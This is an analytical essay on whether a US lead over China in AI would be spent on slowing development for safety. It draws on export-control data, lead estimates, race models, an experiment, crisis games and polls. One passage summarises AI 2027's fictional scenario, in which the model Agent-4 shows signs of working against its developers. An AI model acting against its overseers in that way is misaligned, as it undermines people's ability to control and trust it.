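# Would the US government and AI labs use a lead in AI to slow down for safety?

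## The claim that a lead in AI buys time for caution

A handful of American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable AI systems, known as frontier models. Chinese companies are some months behind. The US government tries to keep them behind with export controls, which restrict sales to China of advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. Supporters usually defend the controls on military and economic grounds. Some also argue on safety grounds that a country can develop a dangerous technology slowly if it is comfortably ahead, but not if a rival is close behind.

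In this argument, a lead is the time a follower would need to reach the leader's present capability. Spending a lead means accepting a smaller one in exchange for slower or more careful development. If the follower keeps up its pace, a leader that works at half speed for six months loses three months of its lead, and one that stops for six months loses six. People in the field call any deliberate cut in the rate of progress a slowdown, and a slowdown to zero a pause.

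### How export controls are meant to create a lead

Training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of computation on specialised chips. Companies that cannot buy the best chips must train smaller models, or train the same models later. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimated that the US had about ten times China's computing power, and that a tenfold advantage gave a lead of roughly one to two years.

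Alexander also cited projections by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, of how much computing power each country would add in 2026. The US would add 31 times as much as China if no chips were smuggled, 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate, and about twice as much if Washington allowed direct sales of advanced chips, as it was then considering. By these projections, the size of the lead depends heavily on how strictly officials write and enforce export rules.

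The controls also give only a temporary advantage. Alexander reports that China expects to catch up in chip production in about ten years. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and a strong supporter of the controls, thinks they can buy a few years at most before China makes good enough chips of its own.

### Three statements of the argument

The best-known version of this argument is in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He expected AI systems to take over much of the work of building their successors (recursive self-improvement), and so to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it within months. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he wrote that safety might require a delay of, say, six months during this process, or might require a lab to devote a large fraction of its computing power to alignment research,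 the work of making AI systems reliably do what their makers intend. A country two years ahead could "cash in" part of its lead to do this, but he thought a country only two months ahead would have no margin and would almost certainly race.

Aschenbrenner called the export controls "a huge deal", but he did not expect them alone to hold China back. He judged that the older chips China could already make were good enough, that China could build power plants much faster than the US, and that its spies could easily steal the key methods from American labs. In his account, the lead depends at least as much on security at the labs as on export controls.

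His case is in tension with his belief that a lead of mere months could bring complete military dominance, because the first country with superhuman AI could disable its rivals' weapons. If he is right, every month given up for safety is a month of possibly decisive advantage lost, so a government that agrees with him has a strong reason to keep its whole lead. A two-year lead eases this tension, since using six months of it would still leave eighteen, but a lead of eight or nine months does not ease it much.

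*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month scenario in which an AI company must decide whether to use its lead to slow down. The fictional American company, OpenBrain, is two months ahead of its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In the autumn of 2027, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their best model, Agent-4, is working against them. The safety team wants to shelve it, but other researchers and executives answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would sacrifice America's lead. The scenario then splits into two endings, one in which the company races on and one in which it slows down.

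In the slowdown ending, a joint committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to slow down, under heavy public pressure. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and replaces it with a more transparent model. The new model makes AI research go 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4, and by December OpenBrain's two-month lead is gone. The President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to close the AI projects of the five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power rises from 20 to 50 percent, five times DeepCent's share. Because it has far more chips, OpenBrain is slightly ahead again by February 2028, with a model it can trust.

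*AI 2027* is fiction. Its authors wrote the racing ending first, based on what seemed most plausible to them, and then asked how the same starting point could lead to humans staying in control. The scenario therefore shows how a company could use a lead, but its authors guessed that the company would race. They prefer the slowdown to the race but do not recommend the rest of the slowdown ending. In their later scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, the US and China instead strike a verified deal, followed by what Rodriguez and Cox describe as a cautious decade of work on alignment.

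Amodei, who runs a leading lab, makes the most modest of the three versions of the claim. He published his essay "The Adolescence of Technology" on 26 January 2026, and Kahn (2026) reviewed it in Fortune the next day, in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*. Amodei rejects stopping AI development, or even slowing it substantially. He argues that if one company holds back, others will make the same advances nearly as fast, and if every company in the democracies holds back, authoritarian countries will carry on.

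Amodei thinks "a slight moderation" is possible. The democracies would deny China chips and chipmaking tools for a few years, and could then use the resulting buffer to build powerful AI more carefully while still finishing comfortably first. Industry standards and regulation would keep the companies from racing one another in the meantime. He acknowledges that this would be difficult because AI promises trillions of dollars a year, and US policymakers had largely rejected even the simple measures Anthropic asked for. Later in 2026 he returned to the subject in essays on pacing, then the term for limiting the rate of progress without halting it.

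### What has to be true

All three versions rest on the same four conditions:

1. The lead is real, and the people who hold it know roughly how large it is.
2. Those people are willing to spend some of it.
3. They can make the other American labs slow down too.
4. The time they gain goes into safety work.

Export controls directly affect only the first of these. They can widen the gap between two countries, but company executives and government officials decide whether to use that gap for caution, and they may prefer to stay as far ahead as possible. Aschenbrenner says little about why they would choose otherwise. In *AI 2027* the choice depends on two votes and a newspaper leak. Amodei relies on legislation to control rival labs, while *AI 2027* relies on something close to nationalisation, with the consent of the companies' leaders.

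How a lab uses the time also matters. It might spend six months without releases developing new products or training a larger model to release afterward. In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, giving it five times the expertise it had before, and Aschenbrenner would also use the time for extra alignment work. But these choices arise only if someone first agrees to slow down, so what follows is mainly about whether the leaders would be willing to do that and how much power they have over their rivals.

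### How large the leads are

The argument concerns the national lead, the gap between the best American and the best Chinese models. But each company is also affected by the lab lead, the gap between itself and its nearest rival, which is usually another American company.

The research institute Epoch AI combines many tests of AI ability into one score and compares the dates on which American and Chinese models reached the same level. It found that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The average is well short of the one to two years that the tenfold advantage in computing power that Alexander describes would imply. His essay suggests that the lead is shorter because methods invented in one country soon spread to the other or get stolen.

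More recent estimates of the gap differ. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, a Mozilla report put it at four months for Chinese models that anyone can download and run. In late November 2026, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) raised the prospect of a gap of up to nine months, citing, among other reasons, the export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one).

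Other reports describe near parity. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) gave a gap of 2.7 percent, from Stanford University's annual AI Index, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, gave one of around 3 percent. These are differences in test scores, and a small difference in scores can represent months of progress. The best models score around 150 on Epoch AI's index, and Epoch finds that the frontier rises by 14 points a year. A 3 percent difference on that scale would be 4.5 points, or nearly four months.

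Even the estimates in months are imprecise. Companies release models every few weeks or months, so a Chinese model seldom matches an American one exactly, and the estimate depends on whether an analyst compares it with the next better American model or the next worse one. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line to each country's results and measure the distance between the lines.

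The choice of how to convert points into months can change the estimated lead considerably. Epoch AI reports that the best downloadable models have trailed the best closed ones by eight points since January 2026, which it counts as four months. At 14 points a year, eight points would be nearly seven months.

Release dates can also mislead about the size of a lead. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model one month after OpenAI released the comparable o1. *AI 2027* argues that the true gap was wider, because OpenAI had probably had a model as good as R1 internally for months. An American executive deciding whether the lead is large enough to slow down must guess what Chinese labs have not yet released, and a cautious guess will make the lead look small.

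Leads between labs are shorter and less steady. In Epoch's list of record-setting models, OpenAI's o1 held first place for about three and a half months, from December 2024 until Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed it on 31 March 2025. OpenAI's o3 took the record back 16 days later, though the error ranges of the two models' scores overlap. By the start of 2026, the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, no longer thought that one company would dominate. Its *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a scenario where OpenBrain has two strong American competitors, both only one month behind.

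Suppose the US has a nine-month lead over China, and OpenBrain alone pauses for three months to study a worrying model. Its two rivals catch up after one month and are two months ahead of it by the end of the pause. The best American model is then eight months ahead of the best Chinese one. OpenBrain has lost its place and delayed the American frontier by only one month. If all three companies had paused together, the frontier would have stood still for three months and the national lead would have fallen to six. A lab in OpenBrain's position can use the full nine months only if someone can make its rivals pause too, since otherwise they will catch up within a few weeks.

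The gap may also change once the leader slows down. On the forum LessWrong, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that the gap that matters is the one during a slowdown. They divide Chinese capability into two parts. One comes from China's own chips, researchers and data, and would keep growing. The other comes from the US, through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and the help that American models give to Chinese researchers. If American companies slowed down and also closed off these channels, China would slow too, and a month of caution would use up less than a month of the lead. If they left the channels open, Chinese labs could keep learning from the best American models until they caught up. Tilmanr and Schaeffer focus mostly on distillation, because they think it matters a lot and can be fixed.

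### What caution costs

Supporters and critics of AI safety rules often misunderstand each other because "caution" can mean very different things. Tests and reports are among the cheapest forms. Alexander estimated their cost from the most discussed proposals of 2025, which were California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal law. These proposals would require the largest companies to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and tell the government if they could.

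He based his estimate on METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that already run such tests on budgets of about $5 million and $15 million a year. Because companies pay higher salaries, he assumed one might spend $25 million. He expected the next big model to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion to train, so the tests would add about 0.1 percent. People inside the labs told him that the real burden was complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a figure ten times higher, or 1 percent. He added another 1 percent for likely later requirements, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. The combined 2 percent would reduce a tenfold advantage in computing power to 9.8-fold. He equated a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years, so the loss would be roughly three to six days.

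This is a good answer to the claim that today's safety rules would make the US lose the race to China, and it would hold even if the estimate were fairly far off. Alexander considers the possibility that he is wrong by a factor of ten. But the estimate leaves out a pause, which is the kind of caution a lead is supposed to make possible. Alexander excludes it on the ground that most people who want a pause want China to pause too, and he counts only measures that let development continue at nearly full speed. He also compares the delay only with the national lead. A few days hardly matter to a country seven months ahead, but they are a noticeable share of a lead like the 16 days that Google held in 2025.

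Some slowdowns would use up most or all of a lead. Aschenbrenner's six-month delay would take most of the seven-month lead that Epoch measures, and OpenBrain's retraining in *AI 2027* used up its whole lead. Pacing would use less. The Institute for Progress points out that "paced" automated AI research could still bring much faster improvement than today's, and need not slow innovation overall. A lab could also withhold a finished model from the public or release it to only a few users, which need not slow development at all and can leave the lab's lead intact.

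Some proposals call for a longer slowdown than any lead would allow. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July on an essay that called for spreading the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. No estimate of the national lead comes near that length, so the essay called for a verified slowdown agreed between the US and China. The claim that a lead buys time concerns a delay of a few months, which American companies and officials would have to choose while a rival kept going.

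## What models of technology races predict a leader will do

Economists and philosophers have modelled this choice as a game, which specifies the players, the moves open to each, and what each player gains from every combination of moves. They then look for an equilibrium, a set of moves in which no player can gain by changing only their own move. Such models can show what a leader would do if it had certain aims and knew certain facts, which helps to identify what the argument about leads depends on, but they cannot predict what the people who run OpenAI or the US government will do.

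### A race for a single prize

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works; otherwise, the AI causes a disaster. Choosing a lower safety level therefore makes a team more likely to win, but also makes a disaster more likely if it does.

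A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by a gap D. The leader has chosen safety level s. If the follower accepts defeat, the leader's AI works with probability s, so the follower can expect s(1 − e). To win instead, the follower must cut its own safety to just below s − D, and it can then expect about s − D. It has no reason to overtake as long as

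s(1 − e) ≥ s − D, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, because its expected gain from winning is exactly s. It therefore chooses D/e, or 1 if D/e is larger than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. With a gap of 0.2, it produces these results:

| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
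| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

In this model, a team gives up one unit of capability to be completely safe, so a lead of 0.2 covers a fifth of full precautions. If full precautions took ten months, the leader would be two months ahead. It would spend those two months on safety at e = 1, but four months at e = 0.5, because the follower would then rather lose than take the risks needed to win.

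In this model, a larger lead always makes the leader more cautious, up to the point of total safety. The leader uses at least its whole lead for safety, because finishing a day ahead is worth as much as finishing a year ahead, so it gains nothing by keeping a margin.

The formula uses the follower's enmity because the follower decides whether to overtake. An American leader could therefore be more cautious if Chinese officials expected to do tolerably well after the US won the race.

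Armstrong and colleagues also drew each team's capability at random from a range and averaged the results. A wider range means that skill matters more than risk-taking. If the range is twice the cost of total safety and e = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 0% | 33% | 42% |
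| Five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams increases the danger here because it shrinks the average gap between the top two. Information about rivals also increases the danger, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. A leader that sees a wide gap becomes more careful, but in these examples the harm from close races outweighs that benefit.

If the teams in the model are companies, D is the lab lead, which export controls do not widen.

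### When the lead itself is valuable

Frontier companies sell their models throughout the race rather than competing for a single prize at the end, and they usually earn more if their models are better than their rivals'. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model this in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* with two firms, each of which can change how fast it develops AI at any time, from a full stop to full speed. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, more slowly than AI does at full speed. There is no danger while the best AI stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster can strike at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits.

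In this model, pacing means advancing only as fast as the safety threshold rises. Whether firms pace depends on the hazard, which is the rate at which disaster would strike if they raced. Let g be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full speed, α the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it.

- If both firms pace, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β). When the hazard is lower than this, racing pays better, and the firms cannot sustain pacing.
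- If one firm paces while the other races, it gives up more, (1 − g)α. When the hazard is higher than this, slowing down pays even against a rival that never slows, so a race in which neither firm ever slows is not an equilibrium.
- Between the two values, both racing and pacing are equilibria, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects of the other.

With α = 2, β = 1 and safety progressing at half speed, the two values are 0.5 and 1. If safety progresses at nine-tenths of full speed, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research therefore makes pacing possible at lower levels of danger.

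The leader's behavior is less encouraging for the argument about leads. In the pacing equilibrium, the leader slows down while the follower keeps racing, and both pace once the follower has caught up. The leader gives up its entire lead in return for the follower's later restraint, and the larger the lead, the longer it must wait.

Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which the leader starts exactly at the safety threshold, 0.1 units of capability ahead. With their values and a constant hazard of 0.9, the leader's expected payoff is 0.370 times its current profit if it paces and 0.345 times if it races, so it paces. By the same formulas, racing becomes better once the lead exceeds about 0.29. So in the middle range of hazard, a larger lead makes the leader less cautious.

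Above the upper value, a leader at the threshold paces however large its lead is. But a leader whose AI is already far beyond the threshold keeps racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much growth while its existing AI stayed dangerous.

The two models make different predictions because in the older one a lead is useful only for winning, while in the newer one it brings in income. The newer assumption describes AI companies better, since they compete for customers every month. It may also describe a government that shares Aschenbrenner's view that a few months' lead could bring military dominance.

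### Several labs at once

American labs usually have more than one close rival. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, found that dividing the industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed. Firms in their model decide only once, at the start, so the result is about the number of rivals and doesn't cover how a leader would use its lead over time.

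In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Gan tried to separate the reasons labs race. He modelled three labs during a takeoff, the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its AI more capable.

Gan asked how much an extra month of delay would have to reduce cumulative hazard, the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the takeoff, before a lab accepted it. Under a common rule that bound all three labs, the threshold was 0.25 percent, which reflects only a preference for earlier profits. For a lab that chose alone, it was 8.3 percent. About 0.5 points of the difference arose because each lab counted only a third of the danger it created, and the other 7.5 points came from competition for commercial leadership.

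In Gan's model, racing labs finished the takeoff in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 69 months and 6 percent under the common rule. Gan assumed the racing outcome, taking both figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and setting the strength of the contest so that the labs would race at that speed.

His estimate of how much the contest matters also depends on the order of the steps and the assumed chance of catastrophe. When he removed the contest first, the chance of catastrophe fell to 12 percent, which closed 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. When he first made each lab count all the danger it created, the contest accounted for only 39 percent of the gap. The average of the two estimates fell from 65 to 44 percent when he lowered the chance of catastrophe at full speed to 25 percent.

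Gan did not study a lab that was already ahead, but his formula for the prize can be applied to one. In the formula, a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning against a rival by 2.5. As a lab gets further ahead, another month adds less to its chances. With his parameter values, an extra month is worth about 1 percent less to a lab three months ahead than to one level with two rivals, 16 percent less to a lab one year ahead, and about half as much to a lab two years ahead. This suggests that a larger lead weakens the motive to race, but hardly at all at the size of lead that labs have had.

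One lab slowing down alone does not achieve much either. When Gan made one lab in his model slow to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut the share of computing power they spent on research only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe fell to 57 percent, a drop about a quarter as large as under the common rule. For the same reason, he expects little slowing from the White House accord of September 2026, which leaves each lab free to set its own speed.

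Labs in Gan's model also slow to the coordinated pace if every lab publishes its findings immediately, because then no lab can get ahead. This slowdown comes from preventing a lead, rather than from using one to be more cautious. Gan notes that immediate publication would also give the findings to foreign rivals, which his model leaves out.

### How long a country could pause

For the national lead, the question is instead how long a country could stop before its rival caught up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models the follower's progress as coming from its own research and from diffusion, meaning what it learns from the leader. In the model, diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower approaches a leader that has stopped.

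If u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops, the leader can pause for its lead multiplied by

(1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u.

With a six-month lead, the leader can pause for about 12 months if diffusion provides four-fifths of the follower's progress, about eight months if it provides half, and six months if it provides none.

Gan uses 12 months in his main case, which is another judgment taken from the AI Futures Project. He worked backward from that figure and found that diffusion would have to supply 81 percent of the follower's initial progress, a share nobody has measured directly.

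In his simulation, a 12-month American pause devoted to safety research reduced the chance of a global catastrophe from 80 to 29 percent, but the follower had caught up by the end of the pause. Most of the benefit depends on the assumption that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's AI. Without that assumption, the pause reduced the risk only from 99 to 94 percent.

The timing of a slowdown also mattered in the model. A cap on monthly risk slowed the leader mostly near the end of the takeoff, when AI was most dangerous, and let the follower draw close then. The cap made the leader's own AI safer but raised the global chance of catastrophe from 80 to 97 percent.

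A larger lead allows a longer pause. In Gan's model, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, which roughly represents tighter chip controls, extended the longest safe pause from 12 to 13.4 months. Halving diffusion, which represents better security at American labs, extended it to 15.2 months. Gan did not estimate how difficult either change would be, but the comparison supports tilmanr and Schaeffer's case for closing off distillation.

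A larger lead lets a government pause for longer but does not make it want to pause. Gan assumes that each government ranks the outcomes, from best to worst, as advancing while the other waits, a mutual pause, a mutual race, and waiting while the other advances. With those preferences, both governments race however large the lead is, unless they can monitor each other.

If the leader and follower agree to pause and can monitor each other, the lead helps by giving the leader time to respond to a secret advance. That time shrinks during the pause because both countries keep adding computing power. In Gan's example, a follower that cheated at the start would need 12 months to catch up. After one year of the pause it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. The countries would find the necessary monitoring worth its cost only until about month 19. A follower six months behind but with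 as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up, and the two countries would not agree to pause unless monitoring became cheaper.

A larger lead can also make an agreement harder. If it gave the leader control of 55 percent of the outcome of a race instead of half, the follower would gain less from cooperating, and the agreement would last only until about month 11. Gan chose these payoffs for illustration, so the dates show the direction of the effects and are not forecasts.

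### Where the assumptions matter

All these models treat each side as a single decision-maker. The United States doesn't have one, because several competing companies hold its lead, and even a single lab may be divided, as OpenBrain is in *AI 2027*. A model that treats the US as one player with a seven-month lead assumes that the labs are already coordinated.

Most of the results also depend on each side knowing where the other stands. Fudenberg and Koh studied races in which firms can hide new models for a time. A firm that secretly races gains a lead before its rival can react. If safety progresses at half of full speed, a firm that cheats for six months before being discovered gains a three-month lead. In the middle range of hazard, pacing fails once the delay in discovery is too long. They suggest embedded evaluators, outside testers with access to a company's unreleased models, as one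 way to shorten the delay.

In an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modeled firms that cannot restart once they stop. If each firm learned only slowly that its rival had stopped, neither might ever stop, in which case disaster was certain. The same could happen if each firm strongly suspected that its rival would never stop under any circumstances. Faster detection usually helped, but at moderate levels of trust it could tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

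This is consistent with the finding that information makes a race more dangerous, because the two results concern different kinds of information. Armstrong and colleagues studied knowledge of how capable rivals are, which can reveal that a race is close. Fudenberg and Koh studied knowledge of what rivals are doing, which lets a firm hold back when its rivals do. The second kind is more useful to a government that wants companies to slow down.

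The models also assume that a disaster harms everyone. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that Armstrong and colleagues give every firm a payoff of zero after a disaster. A leader would take more risks if it expected to escape most of the damage or thought a disaster unlikely. But the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model care only about their own profits, and executives who also cared about harm to the public would find it easier to slow down.

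Developers may not work safely even when they all recognise a shared danger. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, simulated developers who tended to copy the most successful strategy. In a short race where unsafe developers worked 1.5 times as fast, safe development was better for the group whenever unsafe work carried more than a 33 percent chance of disaster. But safe behaviour spread only when that chance exceeded 78 percent. The result was the same whether the disaster hurt only the unsafe developer or others as well.

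The size of the prize for coming first may matter most. In Gan's model of three labs, the prize makes up half of the industry's final value, and the labs divide the rest equally. When he reduced the prize to a quarter and changed nothing else, racing labs cut their research share from 50 to 8 percent, and the chance of catastrophe fell from 75 to 49 percent. Labs that could do well in second place would have much less reason to race. Many AI executives and officials believe the winner will take nearly everything, so they will behave as though the prize were large, whether or not they are right.

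### Do leads in software last?

Some critics think AI leads disappear too quickly to be of much use. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Abiri (2025) criticises the belief that countries should set aside safety rules to win the AI race. One premise of that belief, which he calls the "Durable Lead Assumption", is that a burst of speed now can produce a lasting advantage.

As evidence against it, he cites Stanford's AI Index, in which the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9.26 percent in January 2024 to 1.70 percent in February 2025. The gap shrank despite America's advantage in computing power and in private AI investment, which in 2024 was $109 billion in the US and $9.3 billion in China.

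Abiri gives several reasons why competitors catch up quickly. The cost of training a model as good as GPT-3 fell from $4.6 million in 2020 to $450,000 in 2022. Developers openly released about two-thirds of the foundation models of 2023, and researchers take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Export controls also pushed Chinese companies to stockpile chips and use them more efficiently. He concludes that it is foolish to give up safety for an advantage that will last only months.

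The implications of Abiri's evidence for a slowdown depend on which model is closer to the truth. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that is barely ahead of a hostile rival takes almost no precautions, so the evidence would suggest less caution. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a small lead is easier to give up, so the same evidence could mean that pacing is more likely.

The best reply to Abiri is that a temporary lead is still useful if it exists when the leader wants to slow down. The gap in test scores can also narrow while the gap in time stays steady, and Epoch AI's estimates of the national lead suggest that this is closer to what has happened. Chinese models keep reaching the level of earlier American models, but by then the American models have improved.

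Gan's work on catch-up times strengthens this reply. Several of the causes Abiri lists are ways of learning from the leader, and these help a follower less as it approaches a paused leader. They can quickly bring China close to the American frontier, but China would need its own research to pass it. A lead that looks short while both countries are advancing could therefore last longer during a pause.

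The reply is weaker if China depends less on American work than Gan assumes. Abiri's example of DeepSeek, which trained its model on less powerful chips than American companies could use, suggests that Chinese labs can make important advances themselves. If they made most of their progress without relying on American work, a six-month lead would allow a pause of little more than six months, and less if China's computing power were growing quickly.

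## Experiments, crisis simulations and opinion polls

The models above describe how a calculating leader would act. Researchers have also put people into small races and mock crises to see how they behave, and pollsters have asked American voters whether they would trade speed for safety. Nobody in these studies was deciding what to do with a real lead, so the results may not fully apply to the people who are.

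### A race played for money

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of strangers play companies racing for "technological supremacy". They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 340 finished.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a company forward one step, and Unsafe moved it one and a half. A race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. Players also earned a few points in every round:

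| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| You choose Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| You choose Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The risk grew with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe. A player who always chose Unsafe faced a risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

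In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60 percent, two players who always choose Safe tie and get 59 points each. Two who always choose Unsafe also tie, but the risk of setbacks lowers their expected return to 27 points each. Against a rival who always chooses Safe, however, a player who chooses Unsafe just once wins the whole prize, with a setback risk of about 7 percent and an expected return of 103 points. Each player therefore has a strong reason to edge ahead but little reason to build a large lead, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, where finishing just ahead is as good as finishing far ahead.

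From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent when it was 60 or 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, and that people's willingness to take risks, measured with a separate choice of gambles, would affect how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction.

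The clearest other pattern was that players responded to their rivals. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

They also concluded that players were more cautious when ahead and less cautious when behind, which would support the idea that a lead in AI makes slowing down for safety more likely. The evidence for their conclusion is thin. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead cut the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. But if position made no difference, chance would produce an effect that large 5 to 11 percent of the time, depending on the version of the analysis.

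The pattern also does not hold for all leaders. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the same estimates imply that each extra step of lead raised the odds of choosing Unsafe again by about a fifth. That rise could be due to chance, but it does not support the idea that leaders in general ease off. Winners also chose Unsafe more often than losers, as expected when Unsafe is the faster option.

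The players in the experiment also started level and got ahead through their own earlier choices, so the leaders included many people who were already inclined to take risks. Giving one player in each pair a random head start would better test the effect of a lead.

Fernández Domingos and Han simulated a population with four strategies to explain why players copied each other. One was to always play Safe, and another was to always play Unsafe. The other two were to copy the rival's last move after opening with either Safe or Unsafe. Simulated players tended to adopt whatever earned more. Always playing Unsafe did best when the maximum risk was 10 percent, opening with Unsafe and then copying did best at 60 percent, and opening with Safe and then copying did best at 90 percent. The real players were much less consistent, and the simulation matched them best when earnings had only a weak influence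 on which strategies spread.

The simulation shows how caution can last between rivals who both start carefully and fear a setback. But none of the four strategies depends on who is ahead, so the simulation provides no evidence about how a leader would behave.

The players were also very unlike AI executives. They could win only a few pounds, while executives have billions of dollars and their careers at stake, and 44 percent of the players analysed were from South Africa. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, while a lab's failure could hurt everyone. The finding about copying probably applies to AI labs better than the one about leads, because it fits the models in which firms hold back only if they can see their rivals doing the same. But players saw each rival's move immediately, whereas labs can hide their newest models for months.

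### Officials and experts in a staged crisis

In a tabletop exercise, players act as governments or companies and respond to events that a facilitator describes. *Intelligence Rising*, one of the longest-running such exercises on AI, began in 2018 as a free-form scenario and became a structured game a year later. Its players represent countries, including China, and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to build radically transformative AI.

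The three lead facilitators ran games from September 2020 to July 2024, and then an independent interviewer asked them what they had learned. Their conclusions are judgements based on many games. This is a good way to identify recurring problems, but it does not measure how often a team with a lead gave some of it up.

RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government, runs a larger programme called Day After AGI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work. Girven of RAND says his team had run 52 sessions by October 2025, using nine crisis scenarios, with policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. He reports 1,400 player hours, which implies about 13 players per two-hour session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations.

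The players usually advise a government in the first hours of a crisis. In the four runs covered by RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency*, they played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that prepares decisions for the President.

The most relevant result comes from another scenario, described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025). Players' advice depended on how much time they thought the US had to respond to the development of an AGI, and that depended on what they took an AGI to be. Players who thought it would give a decisive advantage to whoever had it first wanted a more aggressive response, one that would bypass the government's usual procedures.

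This fits the prediction in Gan's model that the size of the prize matters most. It also suggests a problem with hoping that officials will use a lead for caution. The officials most worried about losing the lead would be the most likely to skip the usual procedures that help slow a government down, such as consulting other agencies and reviewing the evidence.

RAND designs its games to prepare policymakers and test strategies, so they produce arguments and recommendations rather than a measure of how often leaders slow down. Such a measure would be hard to interpret, because a game's designers decide how large the lead is and how alarming the warning signs look. The AI Futures Project also has a tabletop exercise, which outside groups can run themselves or ask the project to run. Its designers had already guessed that a leading company would race, so it would be hard to tell how much the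 players' decisions to race or slow down came from the players and how much from the design.

The format also leaves out much of what makes slowing down difficult. A real slowdown would bring losses every week for months, along with complaints from investors, customers and employees. Players in a two-hour session can recommend a pause without facing either. They may also be unusually interested in AI risk, since they chose to spend an afternoon on it. Both would make players more cautious than real officials, although a staged emergency could make them less cautious.

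### What voters choose

Most Americans want slower progress, at least when the question mentions no drawbacks. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a survey of 2,140 adults that the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC ran from 24 to 28 September. Sixty-four percent thought that AI in the US was developing too quickly, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans. Eight percent thought it was developing too slowly.

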